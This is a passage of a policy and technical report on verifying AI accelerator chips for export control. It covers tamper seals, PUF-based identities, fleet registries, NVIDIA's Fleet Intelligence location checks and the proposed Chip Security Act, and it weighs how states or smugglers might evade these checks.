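Seals and cameras can reveal tampering between inspectors' visits. A seal across the lid of a server shows the next inspector whether somebody opened the server, provided that nobody can remove and replace the seal unnoticed. An enclosure PUF needs the same property, and a seal with a random physical pattern is a simple PUF that the inspector reads by hand. A camera records who approached the server and when, but a verifier has to trust the camera and its recordings, and the camera does not show equipment outside its view. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses both seals and cameras between its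 visits to nuclear sites.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft American act would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips as evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA staff had privately told him the company could meet them.

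Both may be right, because they may assume different adversaries. Getting a location signal from a GPU whose owner hasn't opened it is quite feasible, but keeping that signal reliable after the owner has spent a year trying to extract the key is much harder.

### When remote evidence is enough

A rational operator cheats if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost of the attack, *p* is the chance of being caught and *L* is the resulting loss.

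For a large cloud company, *L* is very large. Suppose that reading a customer's data is worth $1 million and that exposure would cost the company $10 billion. Even a 1% chance of exposure makes the expected loss $100 million, a hundred times the gain. An attack on a server would also involve several employees, any of whom might report it. In this case, remote attestation only has to stop cheap software attacks and show which company is responsible, because the company's own interests deter it from attacking the hardware in a laboratory.

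Remote evidence can also be enough to catch a dealer who passes off an older model as a new one, or a technician who puts the wrong GPU back after a repair. A well-funded attacker could beat the check by extracting a key, but neither the dealer nor the technician is likely to have the skill or equipment to do that.

The argument from reputation doesn't hold if a government secretly orders a cloud company to cooperate, because the company then risks much less by obeying than by refusing. According to the essay on TEEs, this economic argument applies only to a particular provider under a particular legal system. A customer whose adversary is the provider's own government can't rely on it.

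### Why it is not enough against a state

A state that smuggles GPUs openly may not care about being caught. *L* is then close to zero, and the evidence has to make *C* larger than *G* by itself. That is difficult because most of the cost of a physical attack is in developing the method. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million developing a method and $10,000 applying it to each GPU. If it attacks 10,000 GPUs, the total is $10,500 per GPU, well below the price of a new data-centre GPU.

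These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have published real ones for extracting a GPU's key, so a verifier can't know whether *C* is large enough. A state laboratory that extracted a key would have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none exists.

A state may also have influence over the manufacturer. It could then alter a part before enrolment or obtain keys directly, and every check in the table would pass. Researchers are working on hardware that would require less trust in its maker. The essay on TEEs describes plans for a signing chip with a PUF and for chips that outsiders can inspect without destroying them, but the PUF chip alone is a four-year project.

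Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the long term. They find plausible ways to address every technical problem they identified, and conclude that states could eventually verify one another's compliance. But they expect that states could get around checks built into chips or attached to them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They would also use staff interviews, national intelligence and protected channels for whistleblowers, all of which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

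Their six layers of checking must be independent. If each layer missed a violation half the time, independently of the others, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a state that controls the data centre, its staff and the chip supplier might defeat every layer with one well-organised programme. If it could do this in one case out of five, the overall chance of missing a violation would rise to about 21%, and adding more layers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

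## Enrolling and checking a fleet of accelerators

A PUF identifies a die, but not who bought the accelerator or where they installed it. People have to keep records of both for as long as the accelerator is in use, and a single false entry can mislead a verifier even when the hardware attests correctly. The table tracks a hypothetical accelerator that derives its attestation key from a PUF.

| Stage | What goes on record | Whom the verifier has to trust | What a false entry would allow |
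|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Each working die | The chip factory | A good die reported as scrap leaves without a record |
| Packaging and final test | The PUF's public key and the parts in the package | The packaging company and its test machines | A key made in software gets the identity of an accelerator |
| Certification | The manufacturer's signature on the public key | Everyone who can use the signing key | Any number of fictitious accelerators |
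| Shipment | Buyer and destination | The exporter and distributors | A smuggled accelerator appears to be with an approved buyer |
| Installation | Site and host server | The operator or installer | Later checks compare the accelerator with the wrong site |
| Periodic checks | Time and result | The verifier's staff and software | A missing accelerator appears to be present |
| Repair | Replaced parts and any new key | The technician | Another device takes over the identity |
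| Resale | New owner and site | The seller and the buyer | The accelerator goes to somebody other than the named buyer |
| Retirement | Proof of destruction | The recycler | An accelerator listed as destroyed keeps working elsewhere |

### The first record

A manufacturer can first identify a die at wafer test, when a machine touches probes to every die before the wafer is cut. Recording the dies at this point lets the manufacturer count the good ones before sending them to another company for packaging. But packaging exposes the die to heat and mechanical stress, which may change its PUF response. A manufacturer could therefore record a simple identifier at wafer test and create the attestation key at final test, when the die is in its package.

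*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) describes how a packaging company could carry out this enrolment. The company's test machine runs a signed program, and a hardware security module confirms the machine's identity. The module then signs a manifest that links the PUF measurement to a device number, wafer and production lot. The manifest goes to the chip designer's repository, and the packaging company keeps only pass or fail results and non-sensitive logs.

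Having the tester sign each measurement makes it hard for a dishonest employee to edit the records later. It offers less protection against a company that connects something other than the accelerator to the tester, because the signature identifies the tester and not the object it measured.

Missing registry entries are harder to find than false ones. If a factory reports 1% of 100,000 good dies as defective, 1,000 accelerators could leave the factory without being registered. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the number of dies on each wafer with the numbers packaged, stored and scrapped, and then inspect the scrap.

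### Keeping track after the sale

A smuggler has no reason to let a stolen accelerator respond to a verifier, so the main sign of diversion is a missing response. Accelerators that are broken, in storage or on their way to a repair shop also don't respond. Suppose that 5% of a fleet of 100,000 need repair each year and each repair takes two weeks. About 190 accelerators are then away at any time, and an operator could hide a few stolen ones among them. The verifier therefore needs a deadline for each absence and an explanation for any accelerator that misses it.

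Re-enrolling an accelerator after a repair that changes its key creates the same opportunity for substitution as re-enrolling it after drift. At resale, the buyer can have the accelerator sign a new nonce before paying, and both parties can sign a record of the transfer. If the new owner wants the accelerator to have a new identity for privacy, somebody has to keep a record linking it to the old one, or the accelerator's earlier history can't be traced.

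When an accelerator is retired and recorded as destroyed, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. If the accelerator later tries to attest, the verifier will know that the record was false. However, the accelerator could still run for years without attesting.

### Who keeps the records

The choice of database depends partly on whether its contents must stay secret. Public keys are safe to share, but strong-PUF responses and seeded GPU fingerprints are not.

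A manufacturer is the obvious record keeper because it already makes the first measurement and handles many of the repairs. But it has a commercial interest in not discovering that its customers smuggle, and its records reveal who is buying how much computing power. A regulator has less of a conflict of interest and can punish false reports, but it depends on the manufacturer for the first entry. Foreign buyers may also object to telling another government where their data centres are.

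Certificates remove most of the need for a device database, because a verifier can check one without consulting a list of devices. However, a certificate issued at the factory can't record a later sale, move or repair. The verifier also has to check whether the manufacturer has revoked the certificate, which still requires a small database.

These arrangements can work together. The manufacturer could issue certificates, a regulator could record owners and sites, and both could publish hashes of their entries in a log that allows additions but no changes. Anyone could then detect a rewritten entry, while the hashes would keep the customers' details private. The log wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start.

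### Accelerators sold without enrolment

Each Hopper and Blackwell GPU already has its own certificate, so a regulator could start a registry with those certificates and add PUFs later. For accelerators without a certified key, a software fingerprint may be the only option.

Late enrolment can't reveal earlier tampering or a key that somebody has already copied, and smugglers won't enrol their chips voluntarily. A partial registry can still narrow the search. If sales records list 10,000 GPUs and owners enrol 9,400, investigators have 600 left to find and know who bought them.

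### Several dies in one package

NVIDIA's B200 has two computing dies and eight stacks of memory, and each stack contains several dies from another manufacturer. A PUF on one computing die identifies only that die, which is one of ten parts even if each stack is counted as a single part.

One solution is to give every part its own PUF and have the main die sign a list of their identities. A list is more useful than one combined hash, because after a repair the verifier can see which part changed. However, having more PUFs makes failures more frequent. If each of ten parts fails to rebuild its key once in a million starts, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators that restarts weekly would have a failure about every seven days, compared with every 70 days if each accelerator had only one PUF. The memory makers would also have to add PUFs and enrol them.

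A GPU's main die could also check the other components with ordinary keys, if each component had its own key and certificate. SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's driver uses to communicate with the GPU, can authenticate many kinds of component, so the main die could use it for these checks. NVIDIA's documented attestation claims give one identifier for the whole GPU and don't list its dies or memory stacks.

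InterPUF puts the PUF in the interposer, the layer that connects the dies. This is an attractive place for it because every die in the package depends on the interposer's wiring. The design works as follows:

1. At enrolment, the interposer sends signals along pairs of equally long routes and records which arrives first. It repeats each race, keeps the stable results and hashes them to make a digest.
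2. Each chiplet (a die made for use in a multi-die package) hashes its own identifier and secret together with this digest. The interposer stores the result.
3. At a later check, the interposer and the chiplet recalculate that hash together, using a cryptographic method that keeps each side's inputs hidden from the other.
4. The interposer accepts the chiplet if the new hash matches the stored one.

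The PUF therefore identifies only the interposer. Each chiplet relies on its own secret. If that secret is an ordinary stored value, an attacker who copies it could make a replacement chiplet that passes the check.

Tashdid and colleagues wrote the circuits in a hardware description language and used design software to estimate their size in a 14 nm process. The routing and PUF added 0.05–0.23% to the area of five open-source chip designs, including NVIDIA's NVDLA accelerator. Each chiplet also needs an encryption circuit, which added 0.5–2%. The PUF race takes about 2 nanoseconds, but the joint calculation brings a complete check to 5–30 microseconds, which is still negligible at start-up.

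The evidence for the PUF comes from five simulated chips. Responses from different chips differed at 46% of positions, and repeated readings of the same chip differed at 1.9%. These results largely reflect the simulation's assumptions, since it gave each chip its own random delays and added a chosen amount of noise.

A modelling attack with 8,000 challenge–response pairs did no better than guessing. This too is weak evidence that the PUF resists modelling, because the simulated PUF combines at least four arbiters, and Rührmair and colleagues used 12,000 pairs to model a plain design with four. Tashdid and colleagues had not yet built the system on an FPGA or in silicon. The system also needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, and they acknowledge that most interposers still have fixed wiring.

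### What NVIDIA now requires

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The software is meant to help them verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA said it would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

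The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator enrols the agent with a token from NVIDIA's website, and the server appears in an online inventory within about five minutes. Enrolment here means registering a server with the service, which happens long after the GPU leaves the factory.

The agent also collects attestation evidence, which the GPU signs with its built-in key. According to NVIDIA's description of the May 2026 release, its attestation service checks this evidence daily or on demand. On supported GPUs, the identity part of the service therefore rests on hardware.

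The location estimate apparently doesn't rely on attestation. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, describes a method that estimates location from the delay in messages between the customer's systems and NVIDIA's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions server telemetry and delay. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, which documents the inventory format, lists a city, country and coordinates for each server separately from the attestation result, but doesn't explain how the service calculates them. The operator can also assign servers to "compute zones" for different sites, but these are only labels.

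If the GPU's signature doesn't cover the location measurement, a smuggler could use a relay to defeat the system, leaving the server and its agent at the approved site and sending only the GPU abroad. Measuring the delay more precisely wouldn't help unless the GPU itself had to answer within the time limit.

The check is weaker for older GPUs. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide states that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only when they are not in confidential-computing mode. Hopper GPUs can run the service without attestation, even though their hardware can produce signed reports. For an H100, an auditor must rely on serial numbers and other identifiers that the host's software supplies, and an operator who controls the host could falsify them.

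NVIDIA can sign the inventory report for an auditor. As NVIDIA's instructions explain, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The agent could still have supplied false information. NVIDIA doesn't publish these signatures in a public log, so an outsider can't check whether it has given different reports to different auditors.

The inventory keeps the original enrolment date when an operator re-enrols a server, and records when a server leaves the service. The default retention period is 365 days, so auditors who visit less than once a year should collect signed reports between visits.

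### The Chip Security Act

The proposed American law could make location checks compulsory for more exporters. In November 2026, negotiators were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), published by AIAIAI.FYI on 8 December, cites a Bloomberg report that the House bill now included the proposal and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

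The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. As Rehman quotes it, the requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a GPU that stays with its present owner would seem to be exempt. The mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which makes an early requirement for PUFs unlikely. Commerce would choose the mechanism and could opt for inspections instead of anything in the chip.

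NVIDIA belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which objected to the tracking requirements in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster introduced the act with Bill Huizenga. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that NVIDIA's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but had never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

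The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to the existing H100 prototypes in reply. It also objects to the industry's demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, since nobody can test at that scale without deploying the technology. This objection is fair, and a trial could instead start with a few thousand GPUs and an independent team paid to try to fake their locations.

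### Estimates for agreements between states

Published assessments are more optimistic about identifying chips than about protecting them from attack by a state. Certificates for individual chips are already in use, and the main gap is proof that nobody has copied the key. The essay on permissionless TEEs describes a signing chip with a PUF as a four-year project, and adding one to a data-centre accelerator would take further work.

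Petrie et al. and Baker et al. are hopeful about tamper-proofing in the long run, but today's enclosures and on-chip checks would probably not stop a state from tampering. An agreement that started soon could therefore use chip identities to organise inspections, but couldn't rely on the chips to replace them.

### Surveillance, shutdowns and dependence on one company

Buyers have already objected to tracking. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), they cited unnamed American experts who said NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. When NVIDIA later introduced its fleet software, it responded to such concerns by saying that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It also said that the service was optional and that the agent could only read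 data.

The service is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. It also collects far more than an export authority needs, including power use, temperature and how busy each GPU is. Those readings could reveal when a company was training a large model. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so operators can see what it sends, but publishing the code doesn't limit what happens to the data afterwards.

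A verifier could manage with only a signature, the time and an approximate location. In *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) propose proofs of location that protect privacy. They also warn that location estimates based on internet addresses are easy to fake with a virtual private network. An accelerator with a PUF could also derive a different key for each verifier, so that two verifiers couldn't combine their records. The manufacturer would have to certify each key.

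The fear of remote shutdowns also has a basis. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's planned bill would direct regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Fleet Intelligence can't do this, and Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA couldn't use it to switch off GPUs it found in China. A PUF only identifies a chip, so disabling one requires a separate mechanism.

Reliable identities would make it easier to shut down selected accelerators. A manufacturer could write firmware that starts only with a signed licence for that particular accelerator. Because NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed-source, a buyer can't rule out that it already does this or that an update will add it. Refusing updates is a poor defence, since old firmware may eventually fail attestation.

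Operators also object to depending on one company. They already rely on NVIDIA for certificates and reference values, and Fleet Intelligence adds location estimates and audit reports. NVIDIA can withhold business from operators who refuse. The headline of *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

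Some sellers are willing to accept this in return for access to GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia. He worried that new American licensing rules for five countries, including Malaysia, could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs.

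Buyers can reduce their dependence on the manufacturer by keeping their own records. On delivery, a buyer could inspect each accelerator and record its public key. The buyer could later use that record to check whether signatures were made with the same key, without asking the manufacturer. The buyer would still have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what happened before delivery, and would need its reference values to judge the firmware.
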